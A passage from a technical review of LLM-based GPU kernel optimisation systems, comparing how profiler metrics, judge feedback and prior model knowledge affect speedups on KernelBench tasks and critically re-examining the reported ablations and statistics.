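|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 32 of 42 | 3.35 | 6.59 | 23 |
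| Errors and raw metrics | 36 of 42 | 1.77 | 3.45 | 12 |
| Full KernelPro | 42 of 42 | 4.00 | 6.91 | 28 |

"Solved" here means correct and faster than PyTorch, so the column shows fast₁, not the correctness rate. Unsolved tasks count as a speedup of 1.

The team compared the versions task by task with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks for a consistent difference between two versions on the same tasks. The errors-only version beat the raw-metrics version (p = 0.0007). The full system beat both the errors-only version (p = 0.0078) and the raw-metrics version (p < 0.0001).

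KernelPro's full system achieved a speedup about 19% higher than with no profiling by geometric mean, but only 5% higher by arithmetic mean. Gai and colleagues emphasise its 125% gain over raw metrics, but raw metrics gave the worst result of the three setups, and a user could leave them out. A model with no profiler could get most of KernelPro's speedup on these tasks if it had hundreds of attempts.

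The version given raw metrics solved four more tasks than the version given only errors, but 24 of its 36 solved tasks ended up between 1 and 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The metrics may have helped the model beat PyTorch, then led it to make small repairs when the kernel needed a redesign. Gai and colleagues similarly suggest that the model tries to improve counters that have little effect on running time, or misreads them because it doesn't know which performance limit applies.

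Counters can mislead. *OptiML* (2026), another system for optimising kernels, warns that some counters correlate only weakly with running time, so a rewrite can improve the counters and slow the program. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PRAGMA*, give an example from a convolution on an ordinary processor. One rewrite raised the number of instructions completed per cycle from 1.37 to 1.49, but its speedup over PyTorch fell from 2.93 to 2.54. The next rewrite cut instructions per cycle to 0.52 but reached a speedup of 4.71, because it needed only about a seventh as many instructions as the 2.93 version. A model that maximised instructions per cycle would have kept the slowest of the three versions.

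A smaller test by Gai and colleagues isolates the effect of the tools better, because both versions received the same raw metrics. It used six kernels for running language models, originally written in Triton, a language for GPU programming. The reported geometric mean speedups are 2.02 with the tools and 1.49 without, a 36% advantage. But the version without tools failed on one kernel, which is included only in the 2.02. On the five kernels that both versions solved, the means are about 1.84 and 1.49, a 23% advantage. Solving the sixth kernel is also a real benefit, but including it in only one mean exaggerates the difference in speed.

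The team also tested whether the model should choose its own tools. When it did, it called only three or four per iteration, and the geometric mean speedup was 1.12. Running all the relevant tools automatically raised this to 1.37 (p = 0.035), which supports a fixed diagnostic routine. Worryingly, though, KernelPro with automatic tools beat PyTorch on only 26% of the 42 tasks in this experiment, compared with 100% in the main ablation. Both experiments used Sonnet 4.6 on A100s without tree search, and the main reported difference is that this one used ten runs per task instead of 15. Five extra runs can hardly explain such a large gap, so something else about the set-up must matter a great deal.

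### AutoProfiler: choosing the numbers without explaining them

KernelPro makes two changes at once, selecting the relevant evidence and translating it into advice. *Less Is More* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to selection alone. Its system, AutoProfiler, has no Judge. AutoProfiler selects which metrics to collect for a given kernel, then passes the values to the Coder, which rewrites the kernel in a single call.

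AutoProfiler selects metrics with a decision tree. At the root, it measures how busy the multiprocessors and the global memory are to sort the kernel into one of four broad groups. Further branches test other measurements against thresholds and may collect more metrics. The leaf at the end of each branch determines the final set of metrics. No model takes part at this stage, so the same measurements always lead to the same set.

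Wang and colleagues built the tree by trial and error on a separate collection of 6,000 synthetic tasks. A language model proposed either adding metrics at a leaf or splitting a leaf in two. For each proposal, they ran the Coder with the old and new trees on the same kernels, and kept the change only if the average reward rose by more than a safety margin. The reward for each kernel is its speedup minus 1, or zero if the rewrite was slower. CudaForge chose its metrics by how closely they tracked running time. AutoProfiler keeps a metric if having it leads to faster code, which is much closer to what a Coder needs.

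The team then compared five ways of supplying profiler metrics on 48 KernelBench kernels, with GPT-5.6-Sol as the Coder:

| Metrics given to the Coder | Speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.197 |
| A random set | 1.215 |
| The best fixed set | 1.314 |
| AutoProfiler's choice for each kernel | 1.379 |
| The best set for each kernel, found by trying them | 1.573 |

Even a random set of metrics did no harm here. A good fixed set provided nearly two thirds of AutoProfiler's gain over using no metrics, and choosing metrics separately for each kernel added another 5%. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for these differences, and 48 kernels is a small sample for detecting a 5% gain.

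The last row probably overstates how much better the selection could get. Wang and colleagues argue for choosing metrics per kernel with an inequality. If $u(k,m)$ is the speedup on kernel $k$ when the Coder gets metric set $m$, then

$$\max_m \mathbb{E}_k\left[u(k,m)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_k\left[\max_m u(k,m)\right]$$

The left side is the average speedup when all kernels use the single best set, and the right side is the average when each kernel uses its own best set. The inequality always holds, so the size of the gap is what matters. In a separate test on 128 kernels with four sets, the best fixed set gave an average speedup of 1.332, and choosing the best set for each kernel raised it to 1.429, a 7.3% gain.

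But choosing the best result for each kernel means taking the best of four attempts, while a fixed set gets only one. A model's rewrites vary even when the extra information is useless, so the best of four would look better even then. The four sets gave the best result for 26, 31, 27 and 23 kernels, an even spread that could easily arise if the sets were interchangeable. Running one set four times and keeping the best result would have shown how much of the 7.3% was due to chance.

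Wang and colleagues also varied the number of metrics. The learned set of four gave a speedup of 1.370. Cutting it to two gave 1.299, while expanding it to six and eight gave 1.261 and 1.231. This is good evidence that irrelevant metrics can distract a model, because the team made the larger sets by adding metrics sampled from Nsight Compute's list. It doesn't show that four is the right number in general, since six well-chosen metrics might have done better. The results also varied between tests, possibly because the tests used different kernels. A fixed set scored 1.219 in this test and 1.314 in the five-way comparison, and that difference is larger than AutoProfiler's lead over the fixed set in the five-way comparison.

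In the full KernelBench comparison, each system got one optimisation pass. AutoProfiler reached a geometric mean speedup of 1.704 and a correctness rate of 87.2%, compared with 1.570 and 78.4% for CudaForge. A single pass is a poor test of CudaForge, which relies on repeated rounds. AutoProfiler also started from a Triton version of each program that the team had already checked for correctness. AutoProfiler continued to improve in a separate ten-round run.

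The tree still worked when the team replaced the Coder with models from four other developers, and speedups ranged from 1.12 to 1.47. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tree captures facts about the hardware rather than the habits of one model. Their conclusion would be more convincing if they had also run each model without metrics, because the models' ranking may reflect only how well each one writes kernels.

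### When more information helps and when it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues had already compared their 24 selected metrics with the complete Nsight Compute output. On 25 tasks, CudaForge's mean speedup was 1.767 with the selected metrics and 1.414 with the complete output. Using the complete output also raised the cost per kernel from about $0.30 to $1 and the time from 26.5 to about 40 minutes. They say that correctness fell as well, but their results show 100% correctness in both cases.

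The difference in speed is less clear than the means suggest. The medians were 1.322 and 1.280, and 84% of kernels were faster than PyTorch against 80%, a difference of one task. The gap in means adds up to about 8.8 across the 25 tasks, so one or two exceptional kernels could account for most of it. The savings in time and money are a better argument for the shorter list.

Zhang and colleagues also compare two of the Judge's replies on one task, a linear layer followed by several smaller operations. Given all the metrics, the Judge recommended merging everything into one complex matrix-multiplication kernel. Given only 24, it identified that the program was reading one input twice and suggested keeping those values in registers, which was much easier to implement. Over ten rounds, the kernel's speed barely changed with the full set of metrics but rose substantially with the smaller set.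 This is what one would expect from information overload, though the team chose the example to illustrate the point.

*ForgeKernel* provides a less tidy result. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeKernel*, split the work between an architecture agent, which plans the kernel's structure, and a coding agent, which implements the plan. Besides profiler metrics, the system can use disassembly, a listing of the machine instructions in a compiled kernel. The team removed one component at a time and measured the result against expert-written kernels on three operations used in language models:

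| Version | Attention, backward pass | Gated delta network, forward pass | Sparse attention, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +0.6% | −1.5% | +2.0% |
| No disassembly, profiler metrics kept | −10.2% | +16.2% | −5.1% |
| No store of hardware knowledge | +0.3% | −16.4% | +6.2% |
| Initial plan, never revised | −1.0% | −4.7% | −1.2% |
| No template for the plan | +16.2% | −16.2% | +1.4% |

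Without disassembly, two kernels got slower and the third got much faster. Each figure comes from a single run, and a repeat might reverse some of them, so this isn't enough to conclude that machine instructions help with attention and distract on gated delta networks. Two other results need caution for different reasons. The +16.2% for attention came from a kernel with lower internal precision, and the sparse-attention run without stored knowledge used different inputs. Only removing plan revision slowed all three kernels, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, and with one run each even that could be noise.

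### Why raw metrics hurt in one study and helped in others

Gai and colleagues present their raw-metrics result as a direct challenge to CudaForge, which they say passes raw counters to a model, but the comparison is loose. CudaForge gives its Judge unprocessed values only after cutting the list to 24 counters, as Gai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The Judge interprets these values, and the Coder never receives them. KernelPro's raw-metrics version adds about 50 counters to the prompt with no interpretation, which is closer to self-refinement with a long profiler report.

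PRAGMA supports the idea that a model can do the interpreting. Its Conductor agent, which acts as the Judge, gets a short list of metrics that human engineers commonly use, such as occupancy, register use and memory throughput, and can request others. Its prompt also explains what the metrics mean, using summaries of the profiler's documentation. With DeepSeek-R1 and up to 15 attempts per task, the average speedup on a GPU was 2.30, compared with 1.28 for the same system without profiling. Both versions had a success rate of 92%, so profiling improved only the speed. Lei and colleagues did not test the metrics without the explanations, so the result doesn't show whether the metrics or the explanations mattered more.

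Having a model interpret the numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because AutoProfiler's Coder benefited from a fixed set of metrics with no Judge. The amount of information probably matters, since AutoProfiler supplied only a few metrics and KernelPro about 50. The number of attempts may matter too. AutoProfiler's Coder had one chance to improve a working kernel, so even a rough hint about the bottleneck was useful. KernelPro's Coder could write 900 programs without any hints and keep the best. Over that many attempts, metrics that steer every revision towards the same small repair could hurt the result, because they leave fewer attempts for radically different designs. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the raw-metrics version solving more tasks with slower code.

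In *KEET*, Davis, Rydzy and colleagues (2026) compare raw numbers, fixed rules and a model's interpretation more directly. Their tool uses several model calls to turn an Nsight Compute profile into a written explanation. They gave different kinds of report to the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and asked it to answer questions about a kernel's performance and then to speed the kernel up. On the questions, it averaged 82% with KEET's explanation and 79% with the code and a raw table of metrics. Reports from DrGPU, an older rule-based tool, did no better than the raw table. The questions partly tested knowledge of the profile itself, which favours the table, but the raw numbers didn't confuse the model much.

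KEET's explanations helped more with optimisation, though unevenly. Among the 11 kernels, the best speedup rose from 1.28 to 1.64 on a tree search, from 1.32 to 1.85 on a sequence-alignment program and from 1.37 to 1.67 on a heat simulation. On most of the other kernels, the best result without KEET was about as good. Davis and colleagues also found that letting a model select the relevant metrics usually helped when it had a single profile, but made little difference when it had many. They tried three models for writing the explanations, and when they added DrGPU's rules to KEET, the smallest most often gave the best average results. They suggest that rules are especially useful to smaller models, which fits the idea that rules supply knowledge a model lacks.

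Other designers have also stopped passing on full profiles. *EGG* collects the same metrics throughout but emphasises different ones at each stage, such as occupancy when assigning work to threads and memory throughput when choosing tile sizes. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes compressing each profile into a short record of the bottleneck, the limiting resource and the room for improvement. In that workflow, a kernel that is faster on one input size can still be dropped if the gain disappears across the full range of inputs.

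KernelPro's ablation badly needs a control in which the Coder gets the tools' recommendations as a fixed checklist, which Gai and colleagues did not test. The tools contain expert advice as well as interpretations of the measurements, and some of that advice would be useful without any measurements. The most productive recommendation was to move matrix multiplications onto the tensor cores using NVIDIA's libraries. On the nine tasks where this was the largest single improvement, it made the kernel 6.25 times as fast on average. An engineer could suggest the same thing for almost any slow matrix multiplication without profiling it. The 19% gain over no profiling may therefore owe as much to the advice in the tools as to the measurements that triggered it.

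## The case that feedback cannot replace what the coder already knows

If much of KernelPro's gain came from the expert advice in its tools, the knowledge in the loop may matter more than the measurements. Redko, Fazlyev and colleagues (2026) go further in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, arguing that a loop of proposing, testing and revising depends mainly on what the model learned in training. In their view, feedback helps when the model knows the programming language and the usual solutions well. If the model lacks that knowledge, extra rounds can't supply it and may make the code worse.

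### Fixed weights and a changing context

Redko and colleagues compare LLM loops with classical black-box optimisers, which look for the best input to a function that they can evaluate but not inspect. A classical optimiser follows two rules:

$$\theta_t = U(\theta_{t-1},\, x_t,\, y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = q(\theta_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the candidate that the optimiser tests at step $t$, and $y_t$ is the result. $\theta$ is the optimiser's model of the task, such as an estimate of where good candidates lie. After each test, the rule $U$ revises this model, and the procedure $q$ uses the revised model, $\theta_t$, to propose the next candidate. The initial model, $\theta_0$, contains no information about the task.

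For an LLM, the rules become

$$c_t = \pi(c_{t-1},\, x_t,\, y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = q(\theta,\, c_t)$$

Now $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and has no subscript because they don't change during the run. The context $c_t$ holds the prompt, earlier programs, test results and any advice from a Judge. The surrounding software, $\pi$, adds each new program and its test results to the context. Feedback therefore changes the model's input but not the weights that determine how the model processes it.

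The equations alone don't show that an LLM learns less from feedback than a classical optimiser does. A classical optimiser's $q$ and $U$ are fixed too, and its $\theta_t$ depends only on the starting state, the past results and chance, so both systems choose the next candidate by applying a fixed procedure to the history. People designed the classical procedure for searching, but an LLM might also have learned to search well during training.

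Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a related point about the inside of the network. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes its output to a layer with a weight matrix $W$. Suppose the attention output is $a$ without some piece of context and $a + \delta$ with it. Removing that context and adding

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

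to the weights gives exactly the same result, because $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + \delta)$. Reading the context is thus equivalent to a small, temporary change of weights, although the hardware never makes that change. Fixed weights don't rule out adaptation, then. But the equivalence holds even for an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the adaptation is any good. How well LLMs use feedback is a question for experiments.

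### Searching unknown functions

Redko and colleagues first tested LLMs on functions that they could not recognise. The model saw only the allowed range of each variable and its own earlier proposals with their scores, and it had 50 trials to find the lowest value. The main opponent was CMA-ES, an optimiser that samples candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves and reshapes the cloud towards the better ones. These are the averages for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

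| Problems | LLM wins | CMA-ES wins | Area covered by LLM | Area covered by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic functions, two variables | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems, two variables | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 BBOB functions, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 BBOB functions, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

BBOB is a standard collection of test functions. The paper's abstract says that LLMs underperform classical methods at this task, but they did worse on only two of the four sets.

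The synthetic functions suit a search method that simply moves downhill. Redko and colleagues point to their many local minima, and the scoring makes the problems easier still. The score is the absolute value of an expression, so if the expression changes sign, a whole curve of points has a perfect score of zero. In the physical problems, the task is to find two hidden parameters of, say, a spring or a circuit, and good answers are much more isolated. The LLMs did worst with five variables, and more trials didn't help them catch up. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 problems after 50 trials, but on only 5 after 100.

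In a smaller test of how the models search, each model received ten random points with their scores and proposed five more. In every case, the next proposal was closer to the best point so far than to the most recent one. Telling the models to act like a Bayesian optimiser, which deliberately tries uncertain regions, made no difference. In their written reasoning, the models described taking small steps in imitation of gradient descent.

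The coverage figures are weaker evidence for this greedy behaviour. They measure a circle or ball large enough to contain every point tried, so one distant guess can inflate them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71% on the synthetic functions, more than CMA-ES, and also had the most wins there.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) found similar problems in a practical task, choosing 14 settings for training a small language model. An LLM agent that picked the settings stayed close to its starting point and finished behind random search. Two other LLM-based methods varied the settings more, but 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search and 16% for CMA-ES. Both LLM-based methods had the record of past failures in their prompts but apparently learned little from it. The LLM in these runs was Qwen3.5-27B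 with its reasoning mode switched off, which may have made it worse at using the record.

The best result came from Centaur, a hybrid in which an LLM can override some of CMA-ES's proposals and CMA-ES learns from every result. Centaur also beat the plain LLMs on the physical and five-variable problems in Redko and colleagues' tests.

An LLM can also build its own model of the task if it can run code. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 100 trials on each of 24 BBOB functions. When it proposed points directly, it scored 0.460, slightly below CMA-ES at 0.484. When it could write and run programs between trials, it scored 0.661 and beat every classical optimiser in the comparison. On a chip-layout task, the same model fitted a linear formula to the scores of earlier layouts and used it to design the next one. The program served as $U$ while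 the LLM's weights stayed fixed.

This is a strong reply to the fixed-weights argument, but only for agents that can do such analysis. CudaForge's Coder reads text and writes a kernel, with no chance to fit anything to the results. Prior knowledge also mattered in Chen and colleagues' tests. On six practical tasks, the agent's average score fell from 0.595 to 0.465 when it wasn't told what the task and its variables were.

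### Kernels in a common and a rare language

The kernel experiment compares CUDA, NVIDIA's usual language for writing kernels, with TVM IR, the internal language of the machine-learning compiler TVM. Redko and colleagues expected models to know CUDA better because it is more common in The Stack, a large public collection of code. They also measured entropy, or how uncertain the models were about each next token. For gpt-oss-120b, it averaged 0.099 in TVM IR and 0.058 in CUDA. Entropy was higher in TVM IR on all seven operations they tried, for both models they checked.

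The tasks were the 200 in KernelBench Levels 1 and 2, each at its original input size and at a much smaller one. The loop resembled CudaForge's and ran for up to five rounds. If a program failed, a diagnoser wrote three lines giving the root cause, details and smallest fix. If it worked, an advisor proposed one optimisation in two to four sentences. The Coder then rewrote the program. The CUDA advisor received each kernel's running time but no hardware metrics, such as memory throughput or stall reasons, so it had less evidence than CudaForge's Judge. The three models were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

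Correctness generally rose over the rounds in CUDA and fell in TVM IR. For gpt-oss-120b on the small Level 2 tasks, the share of correct kernels went from 33% to 44% in CUDA and from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's knowledge of each language. The Coder can learn from an error message that a TVM IR program is invalid, but not how to write a valid and fast one.

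These percentages describe the programs written in each round, not the best program found so far. For TVM IR, later rewrites failed more often, so the extra rounds were mostly wasted.

The CUDA kernels almost never beat torch.compile, before or after feedback. This may be partly because the rules required the Coder to write operations such as matrix multiplication by hand instead of calling PyTorch's tuned versions. CudaForge's Coder could keep PyTorch's versions of such operations and improve the rest. The CUDA results are therefore evidence that feedback can help repair kernels, but little evidence that it makes them fast.

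The tasks also differed between the two languages. In CUDA, the Coder had to translate a PyTorch program into a new kernel. In TVM IR, it started from a program that was already correct but slow, and its instructions required a change every round. The Coder also had a long guide to TVM IR syntax, because the models rarely wrote valid code in that language without one. These differences explain how it could produce almost twice as many correct programs in round one in the supposedly unfamiliar language.

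The different starting points could even account for most of the opposite trends. Suppose, as an invented example, that each round breaks 30% of the working programs and repairs 20% of the broken ones, whatever the language. If $p_t$ is the share of correct programs in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.7\,p_t + 0.2\,(1 - p_t)$$

Starting from 65% for TVM IR, the share falls to about 42% by round five, while starting from 33% for CUDA, it rises to about 40%. The real figures were 35% for TVM IR and 44% for CUDA, but with 100 tasks in each group, chance could explain much of the remaining gap. A fairer test would start both languages from a correct, slow program and count how many working programs each round breaks and how many broken ones it repairs.

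The advice also differed. In the TVM IR set-up, a single analysis agent handled both failures and optimisation, and another agent summarised each round for the next. The experiment therefore compares two set-ups that differ in more than language.

### MetaSchedule and the choice of parameters

Redko and colleagues also compared the TVM IR loop with MetaSchedule, a conventional search program that optimises the same starting code. *Tensor Program Optimization with Probabilistic Programs* (Shao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. MetaSchedule changes choices such as tile sizes at random, and a validator discards invalid versions. A statistical model predicts which of the remaining versions will run fast, and MetaSchedule times promising ones on the hardware. It then updates the model with the measured times and repeats.

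The LLM loop and MetaSchedule were roughly even at KernelBench's original sizes, but MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases at the small sizes. The reductions in size were large. For example, one task went from multiplying a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix to multiplying a 128 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 256 matrix.

But MetaSchedule also relies on prior knowledge. Shao and colleagues explain that experts build their knowledge of the hardware into the set of changes it can try. Those changes also preserve what the code computes, whereas an LLM rewriting the text can break it. Redko and colleagues ran MetaSchedule at its default settings and gave the LLM five rounds, so they didn't match the number of programs each could test. Their result shows that a good specialised tool can beat an LLM loop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the LLM's prior knowledge.

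They attribute the LLM's losses to its tendency to use the same parameters whatever the input size. To show this, they asked two models to write CUDA kernels in a single attempt for a grid of input sizes. About 80% of the kernels for one fused convolution used 256 threads per block. The tendency was weaker for other operations, with about 40% of the softmax kernels using 256 threads and roughly a quarter of the matrix multiplications using tiles of 32.

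Repeating the input size at the end of the prompt, with an instruction to optimise for it, had no effect. But both versions of the prompt already gave the size in the reference code, so the test doesn't show that the models would do equally well without that information.

Redko and colleagues then varied the parameters by hand to see what the habit costs:

| Operation and size | Best setting | Model's usual setting | Slowdown |
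|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 32 × 512 | 64 threads | 256 threads | 1.01 |
| Softmax, 1,024 × 16,384 | 1,024 threads | 256 threads | 1.76 |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 × 32 | tiles of 16/8/64 | tiles of 32/32/32 | 1.03 |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | tiles of 64/64/64 | tiles of 32/32/32 | 1.67 |

The habit hurts performance heavily on large inputs but by only 1% to 3% on the smallest, so it can't easily explain why MetaSchedule pulled ahead at small sizes. Since 4,096 is not an unusual matrix size, the models seem to use the same default everywhere, rather than one that fails only on unfamiliar sizes.

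Another experiment gives better evidence that LLMs search kernel parameters poorly. It compared gpt-oss-120b with TPE, a classical optimiser, on nine matrix multiplications and nine softmax workloads. Each method had 50 trials to choose the thread counts and tile sizes, and the CUDA code was held constant so that neither could break it. TPE found the faster setting on 14 of the 18 workloads. The LLM's best matrix multiplications took about 8% longer than TPE's on average, and its best softmax kernels about 23% longer. For softmax, 84% of the LLM's thread counts fell in the lowest part of the range, compared with 14% of TPE's.

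An LLM loop could use TPE for this part of the job. The LLM would still have to choose the algorithm and write the code, which TPE can't do.

### Feedback against independent attempts

Feedback beat independent attempts in most settings. Redko and colleagues built a sampling agent that wrote five programs separately, turned each result into one sentence of advice, then wrote a sixth program using all five programs, their results and the advice. The sampling agent used up to 11 model calls, against 10 for the feedback loop. The feedback loop improved on the first program more often, except in CUDA at the original sizes, where the two were close. It also had the advantage in TVM IR, so feedback was useful even in the language where correctness fell.

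However, the scoring favours the feedback loop, which gets credit if any program from rounds two to five improves on the first, while the sampling agent gets credit only for its sixth program. A fairer comparison would also count the best of the five independent attempts.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared independent sampling with feedback-based refinement, allowing each 30 attempts per task. It adapted 200 KernelBench tasks to Ascend C, a language for Huawei's AI chips that has little public code. With four attempts and a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of Level 1 tasks in CUDA but only 14% in Ascend C. Over 30 attempts in Ascend C, independent sampling solved 11% of all tasks, while refinement rose from 4% in its first round to 22%. Feedback clearly helped, although the model had little prior knowledge of the language.

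Refinement helped much less with harder tasks. On Level 2, it raised the share of tasks with a program that compiled from 2% to 55%, but the share with a correct program only from 1% to 3%. GPT-5.2 could use the errors to learn what the compiler accepts, but not how to write a kernel that computes the right answer. This fits the argument by Redko and colleagues better than most of their own TVM IR results do.

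### Supplying the missing knowledge from outside

Besides retraining the Coder, a loop can add knowledge by storing it outside the model. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) starts from the same concern as Redko's team, that kernel-writing agents depend heavily on the hardware knowledge in their models. Its proposed system saves compiler errors, test results and profiler measurements and reuses them in later tasks without changing the weights.

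EvoKernel, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, shows how much such a memory can do. It stores programs and lessons from earlier tasks, along with documentation for Ascend C. It also learns which items are worth retrieving. Each item $m$ has an estimated value $Q(s,m)$ in situation $s$, and after an attempt that used the item, the system updates the value:

$$Q(s,m) \leftarrow Q(s,m) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q(s,m)\bigr)$$

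While the system is looking for a first working kernel, the reward $r$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The step size $\alpha$ controls how far each result moves the estimate. The LLM's weights stay fixed, but the loop now has an estimate that improves with each result, like the classical optimiser's $\theta_t$.

With this memory, GPT-5.2 solved 83% of the Ascend C tasks within 30 attempts, including 76% on Level 2. Feedback plus a good memory can therefore overcome a severe lack of training data, though some of the gain may come from the documentation and starting advice, which the model did not have to discover through feedback. *Beyond Experience* (2026) warns that a memory built only from an agent's own attempts covers only what the agent has thought to try, and argues for adding knowledge from other sources.

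The choice of model still made a large difference. With the same memory system, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1% to 9.5% and solved no Level 2 tasks.

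## Whether correctness feedback and optimisation feedback help separately

Correctness feedback and optimisation feedback both require extra model calls, so a designer might want to keep only one. In the most direct test of whether one is enough, Zhang and colleagues switched off one of the CudaForge Judge's two modes at a time and ran each version on all 250 KernelBench tasks.

### CudaForge with half of its Judge

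| Feedback from the Judge | Correctness rate | Median speedup | 75th percentile | Mean speedup | fast₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 97.6% | 1.031 | 1.238 | 1.222 | 59.6% |
| Optimisation only | 88.4% | 1.061 | 1.483 | 1.509 | 64.0% |
| Both | 97.6% | 1.107 | 1.592 | 1.677 | 70.8% |

The version with only optimisation feedback solved 23 fewer tasks than the version with only correctness feedback, but it did better on every measure of speed. It even scored higher on fast₁, which counts each failed task against a system, with 160 tasks ending in a kernel faster than PyTorch against 149. A second run might shrink or reverse that gap of 11 tasks, but these results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that optimisation feedback alone is "ineffective and often wasted", which they attribute to the Coder writing broken kernels and getting no help in repairing them.

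The advantage came mainly from the fastest kernels. The two medians differ by 3%, but the 75th percentiles differ by 20% and the means by 23%. Advice about speed seems to have made a large difference on a minority of tasks and little on a typical one.

The means also understate how well the optimisation-only version did on the tasks it solved, because Zhang and colleagues appear to count a failed task as a speedup of zero. Their definitions don't specify this, but their results for a single attempt by o3 are fairly strong evidence for it. In that test, 144 kernels were correct and 79 of those beat PyTorch, so the median correct kernel was faster than PyTorch. The reported median is only 0.390, so the calculation must include the 106 failures at very low values.

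The mean must also include the incorrect kernels. If the reported 0.680 covered only the 144 correct kernels, their speedups would add up to about 98. The 79 fast kernels, each with a speedup of at least 1, would account for at least 79 of that. The reported median implies that another 46 kernels had speedups of at least 0.39, adding about 18. That would leave a total of only about 1 for the amounts by which the 79 fast kernels exceeded a speedup of 1, so hardly any of them could have been more than 1% or 2% faster than PyTorch.

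If failures count as zero, dividing each mean by the correctness rate gives the average speedup of the correct kernels:

| Feedback from the Judge | Correct kernels | Mean speedup of correct kernels | Share of correct kernels faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 244 | 1.25 | 61.1% |
| Optimisation only | 221 | 1.71 | 72.4% |
| Both | 244 | 1.72 | 72.5% |

The last column, which doesn't depend on how the team scored failures, shows the same pattern. Among kernels that worked, adding correctness feedback to optimisation feedback made almost no difference to speed. It mainly increased the number of solved tasks.

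Correctness feedback may have had a small effect on speed that the average speedups hide, because the full system solved 23 more tasks than the optimisation-only version, and those tasks were probably harder. If the kernels for those 23 tasks only matched PyTorch's speed, the full system's other 221 kernels would have an average speedup of about 1.79, which is 5% higher than the optimisation-only version's average.

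In CudaForge, the Judge gives optimisation feedback only after a kernel passes its tests, when the task already counts as solved whatever happens later. Optimisation feedback therefore can't affect the correctness rate except by chance, which explains why the rate is 97.6% both with and without it. By the same reasoning, a loop with neither kind of feedback should solve roughly as many tasks as the optimisation-only version, about 88%.

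That figure is not very surprising, because such a loop would still have ten attempts. A single attempt by o3 solves 57.6% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, ten independent attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them. Real tasks vary widely in difficulty, so ten attempts would solve fewer than that, but retrying could still account for most of the 88%. On this reading, correctness feedback from the Judge cut the number of unsolved tasks from 29 to 6.

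### What the CudaForge test leaves out

Zhang and colleagues did not run a version with neither kind of feedback under otherwise identical conditions. Its correctness rate is easy to guess, but its speed is not. Some of the speed in the optimisation-only version may come from rewriting a working kernel several times and keeping the best result, and this could help even if the advice were useless.

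They also don't explain what the Coder received when the Judge had no feedback to give. If the correctness-only version told the Coder nothing after its kernel passed the tests, or didn't ask for a faster one, most of its remaining rounds would have done little for speed. The comparison would then show only that trying to optimise a kernel produces faster code than not trying.

It is also unclear whether the Coder in the optimisation-only version still received the raw error log. In the full system, the Coder's repair prompt contains the log alongside the Judge's explanation, although the paper's overview describes the Coder as receiving only the Judge's feedback. If the optimisation-only Coder still had the log, the test removed only the explanation of each error. The 9-point drop in correctness would then measure the effect of losing the explanation, and the log and explanation together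 could improve correctness by much more.

The text and the results table disagree on two figures. Fast₁ for the correctness-only version is 58.8% in the text and 59.6% in the table, and the correctness rate for self-refinement is 92.8% in the text and 90.8% in the table. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking. More importantly, each version has one set of results, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs.

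### Only working kernels reach the profiler

Correctness feedback could still improve speed indirectly. A kernel that crashes has no useful running time, and one that gives wrong answers may be fast only because it skips part of the work. Loops therefore profile only the kernels that pass their tests, which engineers call gating, so every failure uses up a round that could have gone to optimisation feedback.

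*SpecGen* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often feedback gating leaves an iteration without profiler metrics. It gave GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 100 iterations each on ten KernelBench tasks. Only 36.3% of GLM-5.1's iterations and 40.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's produced a kernel that reached the profiler. At those rates, a ten-round loop would get profiler metrics for about four of its programs.

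On the harder tasks, GLM-5.1 mostly wrote code that didn't compile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code crashed more often while running, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the model attempted more ambitious designs with unsafe memory accesses. Both models produced wrong outputs on multiplications involving transposed or triangular matrices, where it is easy to confuse rows with columns.

These rates may not hold for KernelBench as a whole, since nine of the ten tasks were variants of matrix multiplication. It is also unclear which refinement loop produced them, because Guo and colleagues attribute them to KernelBench's own loop in one part of the paper and to CudaForge in another.

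A failed round takes almost as long as a successful one. The models took an average of 707 and 523 seconds to write a program, while testing took 23 and 59 seconds and profiling took about 27 seconds. Skipping the profiler after a failure therefore saves very little time.

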